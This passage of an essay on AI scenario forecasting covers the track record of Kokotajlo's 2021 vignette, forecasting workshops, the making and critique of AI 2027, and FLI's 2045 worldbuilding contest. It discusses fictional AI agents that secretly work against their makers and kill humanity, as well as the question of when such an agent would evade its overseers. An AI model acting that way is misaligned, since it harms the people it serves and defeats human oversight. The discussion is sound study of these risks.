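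The most instructive error concerns the game Diplomacy, because Kokotajlo still got the next step, the arrival of AI agents, right. Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, entered 40 online games between August and October 2022 and finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one. Kokotajlo recalled that its makers kept it anonymous because people who knew it was an AI could probably have talked it into giving up its resources. Little came of Cicero. Companies instead got their agents by rewarding models for solving coding, mathematics and research problems, and the agents arrived about when he had said they would. An outcome that several routes lead to can be much more likely than any one of those routes, so a reader can reasonably trust the outcome a story predicts more than the route it describes. If training on games had a 10% chance of producing agents by 2026 and other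 kinds of training had an independent 50% chance, then agents had a 55% chance of arriving by then.

He also expected companies to turn the same technique into a companion that plays video games with its user. He told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic, since processing video is very expensive and would bring in little revenue. Models did become able to play video games. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and the company's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours.

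Safety research in 2025 went much as Kokotajlo had written it. In the story, researchers set traps to see whether AIs will behave treacherously, and some AIs press a "kill all humans" button. This shocks no one, because other traps produce the opposite result or an AI that explains why Islam is true. Kokotajlo meant the last example as a control, because a single alarming answer is weak evidence if people can get a chatbot to say anything. He later tried briefly to get ChatGPT to explain why Islam is true and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing.

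Propaganda is the largest miss. In the story it shapes elections, divides the internet and paralyses governments. In February 2025 Kokotajlo still partly defended the forecast, noting that Musk had bought Twitter and Trump had created Truth Social. A year later he told Collier that he had "basically missed this", and that he didn't know why. Perhaps technology companies had become less willing to push a political side. Collier thought that models trained on much the same respected texts end up with similar views, which developers find hard to tilt. Kokotajlo added that the effect might be as large as he had forecast without anyone noticing. A reader of the interview argued that he had been right all along, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems shape opinion below the level of politics, but that reading makes the forecast hard to disprove.

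This kind of scoring can't account for what a story leaves out. *What 2026 looks like* describes assistants that shop and chat, but it barely mentions AI that writes software, which became one of the main uses of agents.

### How much the record proves

Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. He still praised Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" in the blog's *Introducing Plan A* (July 2026). Alexander had joined Kokotajlo's team as a volunteer by the time of the first post, so he was not a neutral judge. A less involved reader, christyjestin, wrote in *On AI 2027* (2025) that they would normally have laughed at a forecast of AGI in 2027 and read it only because of the 2021 story. But they also thought many of the earlier predictions were slightly off, and that small errors could add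 up in such a near-term forecast. The record supports this worry, since the story placed chip controls about two years too late and Diplomacy about three. Errors of that size matter little to a general picture of the 2020s, but a great deal to someone deciding what to do before 2027.

Selection bias is another problem. If twenty people had each written a dated vignette in 2021, each with a one in ten chance of doing this well by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one succeeded, and people would now be discussing that one. AI Impacts collected other vignettes, but nobody seems to have scored them against events, and few of them could be scored. Wentworth, for example, didn't believe in the future he described.

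The objection is weaker than it looks, because LessWrong featured Kokotajlo's story while its predictions were still untested, with a comment that it would be useful even if most of them proved false.

Some readers have asked whether Kokotajlo had unusual foresight or simply wrote down what informed people already thought. In 2025 a LessWrong user found *AI 2027* rather ordinary, and wondered whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have felt the same about "What 2026 Looks Like". Kokotajlo partly agreed, recalling that people at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him at the time that it seemed about right. He attributed about two thirds of the difference in how the two stories struck the user to how much the user had learned since 2021, and a third to *AI 2027* being more cautious. He said the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things when nobody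 else does and then extrapolate in a fairly basic way.

The comments on the original post provide some independent support for this. A reader who spent half an hour on a rival year-by-year list expected models to pass the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam in 2023, and GPT-4 did so that March. Kokotajlo welcomed the list, although he thought it had models growing too quickly. Apparently someone who knew the field could make striking predictions without writing a story.

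Well-informed people can also share a mistake. Collier remarked that many people who made bold predictions about AI in 2021, and even relative sceptics, worried about misinformation and censorship. Kokotajlo had shown drafts to people from the workshop, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk. These readers could correct his numbers but were less likely to object to a fear they shared.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been "kind of lucky" to get the exact years right. Asked how much the record should persuade people of his later work, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", because the later scenario goes through more technological changes and is therefore harder to get right. That scenario, *AI 2027*, used the same method and can now be checked too. In early 2026 his group, AI Futures Project, found that the quantities that could be measured in *AI 2027* were moving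 at about 65% of the predicted pace. The 2021 story underestimated capabilities and the 2025 one predicted progress that was too fast, so writing year by year does not by itself get the speed right.

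## The scenario-forecasting workshop and AI 2027

At AI Impacts' workshops, critics objected to whatever struck them as unlikely. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped run a workshop that instead gave critics set questions to answer. He described it in a 2024 post, *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, and named Kokotajlo's 2021 vignette as a model.

### Five stages to superintelligence

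The workshop had three sessions. In the first, each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. In the second, groups of three reviewed, discussed and revised one another's scenarios. In the third, participants had free discussion and made more revisions, then gave feedback to the organisers.

In the second session, readers imagined that a colleague's scenario had come true up to a certain stage. On that assumption, they gave the date by which they thought there was a 50% chance superintelligence would have arrived. They could also estimate the chances that humanity would lose control and that the future would be good.

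Suppose a reader expects superintelligence around 2040. In the first stage of a colleague's scenario, AI takes over routine office work. The reader already expected that and keeps the date at 2040. In the third stage, AI does most of the research at a leading AI company, and the reader moves the date to 2030. The two evidently agree that automated research would bring superintelligence soon, but disagree about when research will be automated. If the reader had kept the date at 2040, their disagreement would have been about whether automated research speeds up AI progress much.

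This gets round a problem that came up with Wentworth's story about Pinky, where readers objected to a condition he had set on purpose. Here the reader has to accept the stage and say what follows from it. But the questions leave out how likely the stage is, and a far-fetched stage can move a forecast a long way. Asking for that probability too would have let the groups check their answers for consistency. Say a reader puts the chance of losing control at 30% overall, and at 60% if the first three stages come true. If the reader thinks those stages have a 25% chance, the figure for all other futures has to be 20%, because

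0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%.

If the reader thinks the stages have a 60% chance, the stages alone contribute 36%, which is more than the overall figure, so one of the three numbers must be wrong.

The organisers also required scenarios to end at superintelligence, so a scenario that ends there doesn't show that its writer expected it. Someone who thought progress would stall for decades could write a very long fourth stage, but someone who thought superintelligence would never come could not follow the brief honestly. The fixed end point also favours events that lead to superintelligence, such as larger training runs or AI that does research. The effect of AI on schools would belong in a scenario only if it sped up or slowed down that progress. Because the scenarios stopped at superintelligence, readers had to judge the chance of a good future from earlier events.

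### What participants valued and shared

Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and Lifland thought a workshop with much more writing might work better. He saw the workshop's main value as getting people to do something they had already wanted to do.

The survey measured satisfaction among people who had chosen to attend, and it doesn't show whether anyone's forecasts improved. Participants preferred the writing to the discussion, but the discussion may still have had a large effect on the scenarios, since unwelcome criticism can improve a text even when its writer learns more from drafting it.

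Six people, about a quarter of the number who answered the survey, agreed to share their scenarios, three of them under their own names. Some participants worked in the AI industry and may have had more reason than others to keep their scenarios private, although the organisers said that nobody had used confidential information.

One reader of the post checked a calculation in the rough notes to a scenario by "Ajeya", presumably Ajeya Cotra. Running 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a month at half capacity gives about 6.5×10²⁵ operations. The reader compared this with the 7.7×10²⁵ that Epoch, a research group, estimated for Google's Gemini Ultra, and noticed that the scenario cited about 9×10²⁵. Lifland replied that Epoch's estimate had been 9×10²⁵ at the time of writing, and that Epoch now gave two different figures in two places. Harris's 2021 story had also drawn precise criticism of a number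 that readers could check.

### Versions for students and conference-goers

Lifland and Romeo Dean, another future co-author of *AI 2027*, ran a modified workshop for AISST, a Harvard student group focused on AI safety. The students read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. Lifland and Dean dropped the questions about superintelligence and doom, which they thought improved the workshop. Workload may be one reason, since with three questions at each of five stages, a reader in a group of three would have had to make thirty estimates to cover the other two scenarios.

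In their place, Lifland and Dean asked for forecasts of how AI would score on seven benchmarks, or standard tests, by 31 January 2025:

- GPQA, a set of very hard science questions
- SWE-bench, in which the AI repairs real software
- GAIA, which tests assistants on questions that take several steps
- InterCode, a test of command-line work
- WebArena, a test of tasks on websites
- the number of tasks completed from a set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems
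- a rating from the LMSys arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers

They later wished they had used only GPQA, SWE-bench and the arena rating, or allowed much more time.

After the 2021 workshop, a commenter had similarly proposed that participants put questions on forecasting platforms. Writers can check a benchmark forecast within a year or so and learn from their mistakes, which they can't do with a forecast of doom. But the benchmarks test only the opening of a scenario, and outsiders can't easily compare the students' forecasts with the results because the students answered through private questions on Metaculus.

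In late 2024 the organisers ran a simplified version of the workshop at The Curve, an AI conference. The template, *[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, allows 75 minutes, with 35 for the run-up to the first AGI and 40 for what comes after. The instructions are to give a "genuine best guess", without trying to entertain anyone or prove a point. The constraint on the story is looser than the first workshop's. Writers must have AGI arrive in a year of their choosing, but they can decide whether it leads to superintelligence and how the story ends.

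The template also lists fourteen groups of questions that writers might answer, or just over five minutes for each group. The questions include how far rivals are behind the leader, whether anyone steals the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), what goals the AGI has, whether there is an international agreement, and what happens to the resources of space. None mentions jobs, elections or public opinion. Writers were free to bring these in, but someone with only 75 minutes will probably use the list. Anyone who answers the questions in order will produce a story with much the same structure as *AI 2027*, whatever the answers are. Lifland had by then been working on that scenario for most of the year.

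### How the team wrote AI 2027

Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 and, according to Astral Codex Ten, founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel he had promised in 2021. Thomas Larsen joined around the same time. Dean worked part-time and wrote the forecasts on computing power and security. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. Lifland thinks this probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

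*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In February 2027 China steals one of its models. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person and secretly works against its makers' wishes. Researchers notice signs of this, someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China's leading company is only two months behind. In one ending they keep using Agent-4, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down and switch to a safer design, the new AI is aligned, and people survive.

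The team did not aim for a particular ending in either the scrapped version or the rewrite. But the writers knew how the first version had ended when they wrote the second, and Lifland said that many features of the earliest draft survived in the final one.

The writers also made themselves be specific where they had little idea what would happen. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story. Many of the writers put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at close to 50%, and Lifland's own figure is lower, so the extinction in the race ending is not a firm prediction, though a reader could easily take it as one.

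Lifland told AXRP that choosing the most likely event at every point leaves extraordinary events out of a scenario. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely month will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event in two years is 52%. He thought the team should probably have included more of these events, but said each one would give critics something absurd-sounding to point to. Writers who expect criticism may therefore make their stories calmer than they believe the future will be.

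#### How the numbers met the story

The team published five research supplements alongside the scenario, and some readers assumed the story came from the team's models. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation built the website, said the timelines model had only vaguely informed the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland then tried to reconstruct what had happened. They had worked on the story and the research in parallel for months, and Kokotajlo judged Habryka's description "somewhat accurate" but thought it undersold the research. Some supplements influenced the story much more than others.

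| Supplement | Effect on the story |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The team put the estimates directly into the scenario, starting with a first version in early 2024 |
| AI goals | Early versions led the team to choose the goals that the AIs have |
| Security | It supported the theft of the model and shaped details such as the cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | It guided the choice of milestones and how much AI speeds up research; it may also have changed the pace |
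| Timelines | It served mostly as a check on a date the team had already chosen |

The date came from Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, which was 2027 when the project began. Before publication, new evidence and modelling moved his median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided against it because it would have taken considerable work and left the implications much the same. Kokotajlo said they would have rewritten it if 2027 had come to look implausible.

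One drawback of the year-by-year method is that changing the date of one event means revising everything after it, whereas the team could adjust a figure for computing power without changing the plot. Keeping the old date had consequences that Kokotajlo did not expect. Many readers took 2027, the year in the title, as the central forecast.

#### Exercises and reviewers

About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario. In each, 8 to 14 people spend four hours role-playing the development of AGI. Past players include researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, most exercises end with superintelligence. Sometimes governments leave power to the leading company or China invades Taiwan, and a few exercises have escalated to a third world war.

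Every exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this moment because it was the last one in the scenario that felt anything like a robust prediction. The writers could therefore learn something from the exercises about how governments might react afterwards, but couldn't test whether the theft would succeed. Cyberattacks occur in every exercise, which is unsurprising given this starting point.

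More than a hundred people gave feedback on the text, including dozens of AI policy and technical specialists. The team thanks nearly eighty of them by name, among them Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about language models, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The group was much wider than the friends and colleagues who read Kokotajlo's drafts in 2021, though many of those named work on AI safety.

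What the reviewers changed is hard to tell because the team has not published the earlier drafts with the comments. Review did leave at least one large disagreement unresolved. Soon after publication, Steve Newman, one of the reviewers, argued that *AI 2027* was a bet against Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can be sped up. The team estimates that humans would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence without AI, and that AI would shorten this to about a year. If just 1% of that century's work could not be sped up, it would take a year by itself and roughly double the total.

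The team endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and another of the reviewers. He argued that once AIs are better than the best people at every research task, slow humans no longer hold up any of the work. Computing power for experiments could still be a bottleneck, and Greenblatt allowed that it might be a very important one. His reply narrows the dispute to how much better a brilliant researcher can use a fixed number of chips, which can't be settled from the scenario.

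### The second ending

The team wrote the race ending first, continuing with whatever seemed most plausible. It then wrote the slowdown ending, in which humans had to remain in control, by looking for the most likely way that could happen. The second ending went through several versions.

Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the team added a second ending because it wanted to know what success would look like and which decisions separated success from failure. The team also worried that a single ending would make the writers seem more confident of disaster than they were, and thought two endings would appeal to more people.

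For a while the team tried to write a safer version, in which people would survive even if alignment took longer than two or three months to solve, but it could not find one that seemed realistic. A long pause needed the United States and China to behave in ways the writers couldn't make believable, so they settled for a story in which a short pause happens to be enough. In the published slowdown ending, the company can't be sure that its new AI is aligned, and it gets lucky. Like Shlegeris's failure to make the world GDP figures consistent, this failure was informative. It showed how the writers viewed governments in 2024 and 2025, and other writers might have found the same pause easier to believe.

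Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the race ending was the only realistic path in the scenario and that the slowdown contained "wildly optimistic miracles". He knew the writers did not intend the slowdown to be realistic, but suspected he found it even less realistic than they did. The team had warned readers that it didn't endorse many of the choices in either branch, and that its policy proposals would come later and look quite different.

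*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, presents a scenario that the team recommends rather than predicts, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and all AI research becomes public. In 2025 the team had thought a far shorter delay too unrealistic to write about. Events and a year of further work may have changed their minds, but the purpose of the writing also changed, and a writer who recommends what governments should do doesn't have to believe that they will do it.

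### What criticism changed

The published corrections to *AI 2027* mostly concern its forecasts. In July 2025 the team added a note saying it had revised its model of when an AI could replace the best programmers, which pushed the median back by a year and a half. A November note explained the difference between the team's most likely year and its medians. In December the team replaced a graph after finding a mistake in how it had drawn the original curve.

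Some of the pressure came from Peter Johnson, who posted his objections on Reddit. He pointed out that one of the team's models barely responded to its starting point, so that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The model assumed that the length of task an AI can complete doubles again and again, with each doubling quicker than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. An infinite number of doublings then fits into

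6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months,

or five years, whether the AI starts with tasks of one second or one hour. In its first reply the *AI 2027* team admitted that it had built this part quickly, but said that the trend was a real possibility and that nobody should apply it to sloths. It also pointed to a second model that relied on the trend much less. Lifland later said that Johnson had led him to see real problems. A longer critique by a blogger who writes as titotal also led the team to adjust the model, though Lifland thought titotal too dismissive of this kind of work in general.

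Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to discussions of AI risk, asked why Agent-4 does nothing in AI 2027 when its makers lock the shared memory its copies use, since it is clever enough to predict that they will catch it and has access to their network. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had thought of it earlier but had not changed the story. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 finds out. If Agent-4 could talk its way out of trouble, the story would lead to the race ending, so readers could take the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

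So each objection to Agent-4's behaviour could be answered with an explanation that isn't in the story, but a wrong curve can't be explained away like that. Replacing a graph also takes far less work than giving Agent-4 a plan of its own and then writing everything that would follow from it.

### Prizes for rival scenarios

The team wanted other people to say where the story went wrong and build on it. On the launch page it announced plans to give "thousands in prizes" for the best alternative scenarios. It then set out the terms as standing offers, with no deadline and no ranking:

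- $100 to anyone who finds an error
- at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast, enough that it would have written the scenario substantially differently
- $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario

AI Futures Project named three existing works that would have qualified: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of The Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. These examples gave entrants a sense of the standard, and possibly of the kind of story the team would like. The team was also judging rivals to its own work, an odd position for a prize committee, though a fair-minded one could still judge them fairly.

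The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have published a list of winners or payments for these offers. In August 2026 Lifland told AXRP that people had submitted alternative scenarios, but that these "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". He was disappointed by how little good work had built on the original, given how much attention it received.

At least two people wrote alternatives to AI 2027. David Abecassis, who had contributed ideas and feedback early on, wrote an alternate branch, which the AI 2027 team linked to from its website. A writer called Yitzi posted *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team welcomed Yitzi's story as just what it had hoped for, though its response doesn't mention a prize. It agreed that this could happen, and used the example of three shocks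 with a 30% chance each to explain why AI 2027 had left such shocks out.

If the three shocks are independent, the chance that none occurs is 34%, and the chance that all three do is under 3%. No shocks is the most likely single combination, but the chance of at least one is 66%. Yitzi's version is much less probable than the original as a complete story, but it is right that something will probably get in the way, which the original gets wrong.

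The team also invited sceptics to bet, which takes less effort than writing. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that by April 2028 *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 vignette. He pays $800 if he loses and receives $100 if he wins, so he needs to be at least 89% confident of winning for the bet to make sense. Most other offers were effectively bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so the team asked for conditional bets on what would follow if one did happen. Like the questions in Lifland's workshop, these would separate disagreement about whether an event will occur from disagreement about its consequences.

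### Should critics have to write their own?

Kokotajlo has sometimes answered critics by asking them to write their own scenario, and LessWrong users have argued about whether he should. One user disliked the growing habit of asking for a whole story from someone who disputes a single step. The user said there are easier ways to settle such a point, and that even small inconveniences put people off, which matters when so much depends on being right about AI. The user also said most of the detail the debate needs won't come as stories.

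A defender replied that people talk about the future of AI in generalities, and that detailed scenarios are so scarce that challenging people to write them does good. The defender added that the person who has done the most of this work has the best claim to ask others for a much smaller effort. They compared this to a shared room that had needed decorating for years, and said that once someone finally started painting it, people who hadn't helped should paint the rest as they would like it before complaining at length.

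Another user answered that new potted plants might make the room unbearable for someone with an allergy. That person's complaint would be valid, and telling them they should have decorated the room themselves would be a bad answer. The same applies to a critic who has found a real mistake but has no theory of the next five years. The defender accepted that someone who thinks detailed stories don't help at all is making a different kind of criticism.

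They also disagreed about whether such requests reduce criticism. The defender saw no sign that they had. Others thought people might respond to the pressure either by writing something or by avoiding discussions where someone could single them out. Many people did criticise *AI 2027*, but that can't settle the question, because it doesn't show how many others stayed silent because of the pressure.

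The history of AI 2027 suggests that short, informal criticism is useful for finding errors. Johnson's complaints began on Reddit, and according to Lifland he never wrote a big post about them, yet they exposed a fault in the model that more than a hundred reviewers had not removed. Dai found a gap in the plot in only a few sentences. The team would have missed both if it had considered only objections that came with a full scenario. Its own bounties reward this kind of criticism, since they pay for a single error.

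Still, a rival story can do things a comment can't. Any reader could have told the team that a market crash was possible, and the team would have agreed and changed nothing, because a crash in any given year is unlikely. Writing a rival story meant Yitzi had to work out when each shock would come and how much it would slow data centre construction, which made the omission much harder to dismiss.

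How reasonable the request is depends on how much work it takes. *AI 2027* took over a year to write, and a critic who wants the $2,500 has to meet a high standard. The template from The Curve takes 75 minutes. On the website, the team suggested a middle option of branching off from the point where a reader thinks the story first goes wrong. A critic can then accept everything up to, say, the theft of the model, and write only what they believe would have happened next.

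## The rules of the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest

For its 2022 worldbuilding contest, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described the world of 2045 and asked entrants to explain how people had got there. AI Futures Project later told rival writers to depart from its story wherever they thought it went wrong and to end their own however they liked. FLI's rules settled far more of each story than Kokotajlo's workshop announcement had, and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the rules in more than fifty comments.

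### The 2019 summit

FLI had tried something similar in March 2019, at a four-day event in Scotts Valley, California. According to FLI's event page, *Augmented Intelligence Summit*, the organisers wanted to test whether people from different fields could form a concrete, realistic picture of a good future with AI, detailed enough to inform policy and research. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI and helped organise the summit, later estimated that 40 to 50 people came.

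In the programme described in Gronlund (2019), *AIS Program*, groups of five to seven people first invented a character and described that person's day in 2045. The next day, each group took one system, such as healthcare or education, and worked out what it would have to look like. The organisers planned to merge the results into a single timeline, then have red teams attack the imagined world while blue teams defended it. On the third day, Shahar Avin, who surveyed methods for exploring AI futures, ran a role-playing simulation.

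Participants also received a starting world, described in Future of Life Institute's *Introduction to Earth 2045* (2019). In this world, AGI exists, but people have avoided building individual AI agents much smarter than humans. The United States, Europe and China each have a vast system of AI services under human control. Together the systems hold a monopoly on nuclear weapons and other large-scale force, follow agreements that each side can verify, and stop anyone else from building a rival. The world economy is ten times its 2019 size, and a trust gives every person on Earth a share of the AI companies' largest profits. Serious harms include upheaval over lost jobs and AI-assisted attacks that have killed people worldwide.

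In this world even the very poor have a "fiduciary AI assistant". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or financial adviser, is legally required to act in a client's interest. If the owner asks for help with an obvious crime, the assistant refuses and tries to talk the owner out of it, but doesn't report them.

Aguirre gave these assistants as his example of what worldbuilding can produce. In Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), he said that the idea came out of the exercise and led to two published papers. The first was Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), *AI Loyalty*, which he wrote with a law professor, a psychiatry professor and Gaia Dempsey, who also helped organise the summit. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise and disclose conflicts of interest and put the user first.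 A shopping assistant that recommends whatever earns its maker a commission is disloyal. They argued that this conflict disappears if the maker earns money from people's use of the assistant, through a subscription or the price of a phone, rather than from what the assistant does.

Aguirre and his co-authors also answered an objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In his example, a user accidentally promises the same evening to his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general, so his loyal assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. They replied that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's manners and concern for other people, within some hard limits, but conceded that this does nothing about users who have no such concern. The second paper, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021), *AI Loyalty by Design*, proposed that designers consider from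 the outset whom an AI system works for. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a more recent discussion of how to create market pressure for loyal agents.

This is good evidence that worldbuilding can lead to research, but the summit's participants may have contributed little to the idea. The briefing already described the assistants, with a large company marketing them in 2029 and the EU and the US adopting standards in 2032. Aguirre and his co-authors also built on an existing proposal to regulate big technology companies as "information fiduciaries". Aguirre thought that he and his colleagues wouldn't necessarily have gone in that direction without the worldbuilding. That is believable, because anyone who describes a day with an AI assistant soon has to decide whose interests it serves, but the people who wrote the brief seem to have made that decision.

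### Four goals

FLI gave the contest four goals in Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*:

- to get people thinking about the future in more positive terms
- to find ideas for its policy work and for projects it could run or fund
- to meet possible collaborators outside its existing network, including artists and writers
- to improve its messaging

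FLI worried that a vivid picture of danger makes people react to the possibility of disaster, however improbable, and so turn against a technology altogether. Telling them how much people can do to reduce the risk doesn't help enough, because it gives them no reason to accept any risk. They need to know what they stand to gain, and FLI thought too few people had worked out what a good future with AGI might contain.

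These goals require different kinds of story. An entry that skips the hardest problems can still cheer people up and supply a campaign with attractive images, but it will mislead anyone who takes policy from it. FLI wanted policy ideas and asked for what it called roadmaps, and it said that several of its policy initiatives had come out of the 2019 summit. It was also considering working with screenwriters and film-makers on fiction based on the winning worlds.

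### Seven ground rules

Every entrant had to accept these facts about the imagined world:

1. The year is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for at least five years.
3. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
4. The US, the EU and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
6. There are still challenges, but there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
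7. The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

FLI reused much of the world from the 2019 summit but removed the explanation for its balance of power. In the summit's briefing, no bloc overpowers the others because three AI systems hold all the serious weapons and keep out rivals. The contest rules state only that the balance has held, and entrants had to explain why.

Anna Yelizarova, who worked on the contest with Aguirre, explained the choice of 2045 on the podcast. Most listeners could expect to be alive then, and the date is close enough for much of today's world to remain, whereas a writer who sets a story in the distant future can reinvent almost everything.

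Entries also had to be plausible and aspirational. Aguirre said a plausible world makes sense, doesn't contradict itself, obeys the laws of physics and has technology that could exist by 2045. This is a lower standard than AI Impacts' critics applied, since it allows almost any treaty between governments, however unlikely. An aspirational world, he said, is one "that we would like to inhabit", which leaves open who "we" are. Yelizarova said that even agreeing on a desirable future would be a huge challenge, and that FLI was not pushing for any particular one.

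Apart from AGI, the rules keep the world much as it was in 2022. One of the people responsible for them explained on the Forum that this followed the conservative principle of "varying one thing at a time". Changing one condition shows its effect only if the others can stay the same. Aguirre told the podcast that AGI could take over most jobs, including intellectual ones, and that productivity would skyrocket. If so, great powers are unlikely to keep their relative positions by default, and holding them steady means assuming that something strong is keeping them there.

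### Seventy items and fourteen questions

An entry had four parts, and FLI expected them to fit together:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045
- two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045
- answers to 14 set questions
- an original piece of art, music, video or other non-text media

For each year of the timeline, entrants had to supply at least two events, such as an invention, and one data point, such as a rise in GDP. From 2022 to 2045 inclusive, that makes

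24 × 3 = 72 items.

FLI accepted shorter timelines but marked entrants down for covering fewer than 23 years, or 69 items, and disqualified anyone who covered fewer than ten years. This was much more than FLI had produced in its own 2019 briefing, whose timeline has 27 items and leaves five of its 24 years blank. FLI called that timeline extremely incomplete. The stories and answers could add another 5,750 words to an entry.

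A yearly quota suits a story of gradual change. An entrant who expects little of importance until the end of 2038 and then a transformation within eighteen months still has to find 51 items for the quiet years. This is possible, but the form makes a steady succession of laws, institutions and inventions look like the natural answer.

The media requirement probably affected who entered. Several Forum users said they could write but not draw or compose, and one planned to keep prompting an image generator until it made something decent. Another suggested that FLI hire one illustrator for all the published worlds. FLI preferred people to form teams and doubled the prize for a team of five.

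The questions shaped the content of entries more than the ground rules did, because many of the questions contain part of the answer.

| What FLI asked | What entrants had to accept | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| How has your world kept AGI safe and controlled? | AGI is under control, and someone saw to it | Who did it, and how |
| How has it avoided major AI arms races and wars? | There was no major arms race | What prevented one |
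| Which new social institution played an important role? | At least one did | Its nature and powers |
| Which new technology other than AI played an important role? | At least one did | The technology |
| How and why has life expectancy changed for the richest 1% and the poorest 20%? | It has changed | The direction and the cause |
| Which human rights does the US respect better than in 2022, and which worse? | Some of each | Which ones |

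The ground rules exclude major wars but don't mention arms races, so an entrant who imagined a frantic race that happened to end peacefully could satisfy all seven rules and still have no answer to the second question. The first question is awkward for anyone who thinks that alignment might be easy, or that a well-meaning AGI might be in charge. FLI asked for a new institution, so finding one in every entry would not show that entrants thought institutions mattered more than technical research.

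Other questions were open. FLI asked whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest, whether there were a few such systems or many, "or something else". It asked how AI had changed national decision-making, "if at all", and which changes in the way countries govern technology had mattered, "if any". Even an entirely cheerful world, where every right is better respected, wouldn't fully answer the question about rights. But FLI didn't ask how hard alignment had turned out to be or how quickly takeoff had gone, and Kokotajlo's main objection concerned facts of this kind.

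### Can AGI be five years old in this world?

The dispute on the Forum began with a reader who thought no entry could be plausible and also follow the rules, as the contest required. This reader expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a singularity, a period of technological change so fast that nobody can see past it. On that view, AI could not still be spreading through the economy five years after AGI. Another reader said that even without a singularity, it would be surprising if nothing had upset the balance of power. Someone replied that they would disagree if "implausible" meant a chance below 5%, and people in this argument were not all using the word in the same way.

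An organiser answered that FLI had wanted a scenario that was interesting, but "not too interesting", and that a fast takeoff wasn't certain. At the time, Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than 60 months. This suggests that the future the rules require is possible, but that they exclude most others. Unless something holds AGI back, the second and third rules need a takeoff that long, so by this estimate they limit entrants to scenarios with about a 20% chance of happening. Requiring peace and a stable balance of power would lower that chance further.

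The most careful defence came from the commenter whose definition of slow takeoff puts an eight-year doubling of the world economy before any two-year one. Suppose that growth reaches 9% a year, roughly twice its recent rate by the commenter's reckoning, halfway through those eight years, and call the AI of that moment AGI. Then

4 years remain of the eight-year doubling
\+ 2 years for the two-year doubling
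= 6 years

before the first half-year doubling, which comes before the singularity. AGI can therefore be five years old in a world that people would still recognise.

The arithmetic works, but on these assumptions it leaves entrants a window of only about a year. If AGI is five years old in 2045, the economy is already halfway through its two-year doubling, growing at about 41% a year, and is twice as large as it was when AGI arrived. If AGI is seven years old, the half-year doublings have begun. A writer can widen the window by assuming slower growth, as FLI did in 2019, when it imagined growth averaging 10% and reaching at most 20% in the early 2040s.

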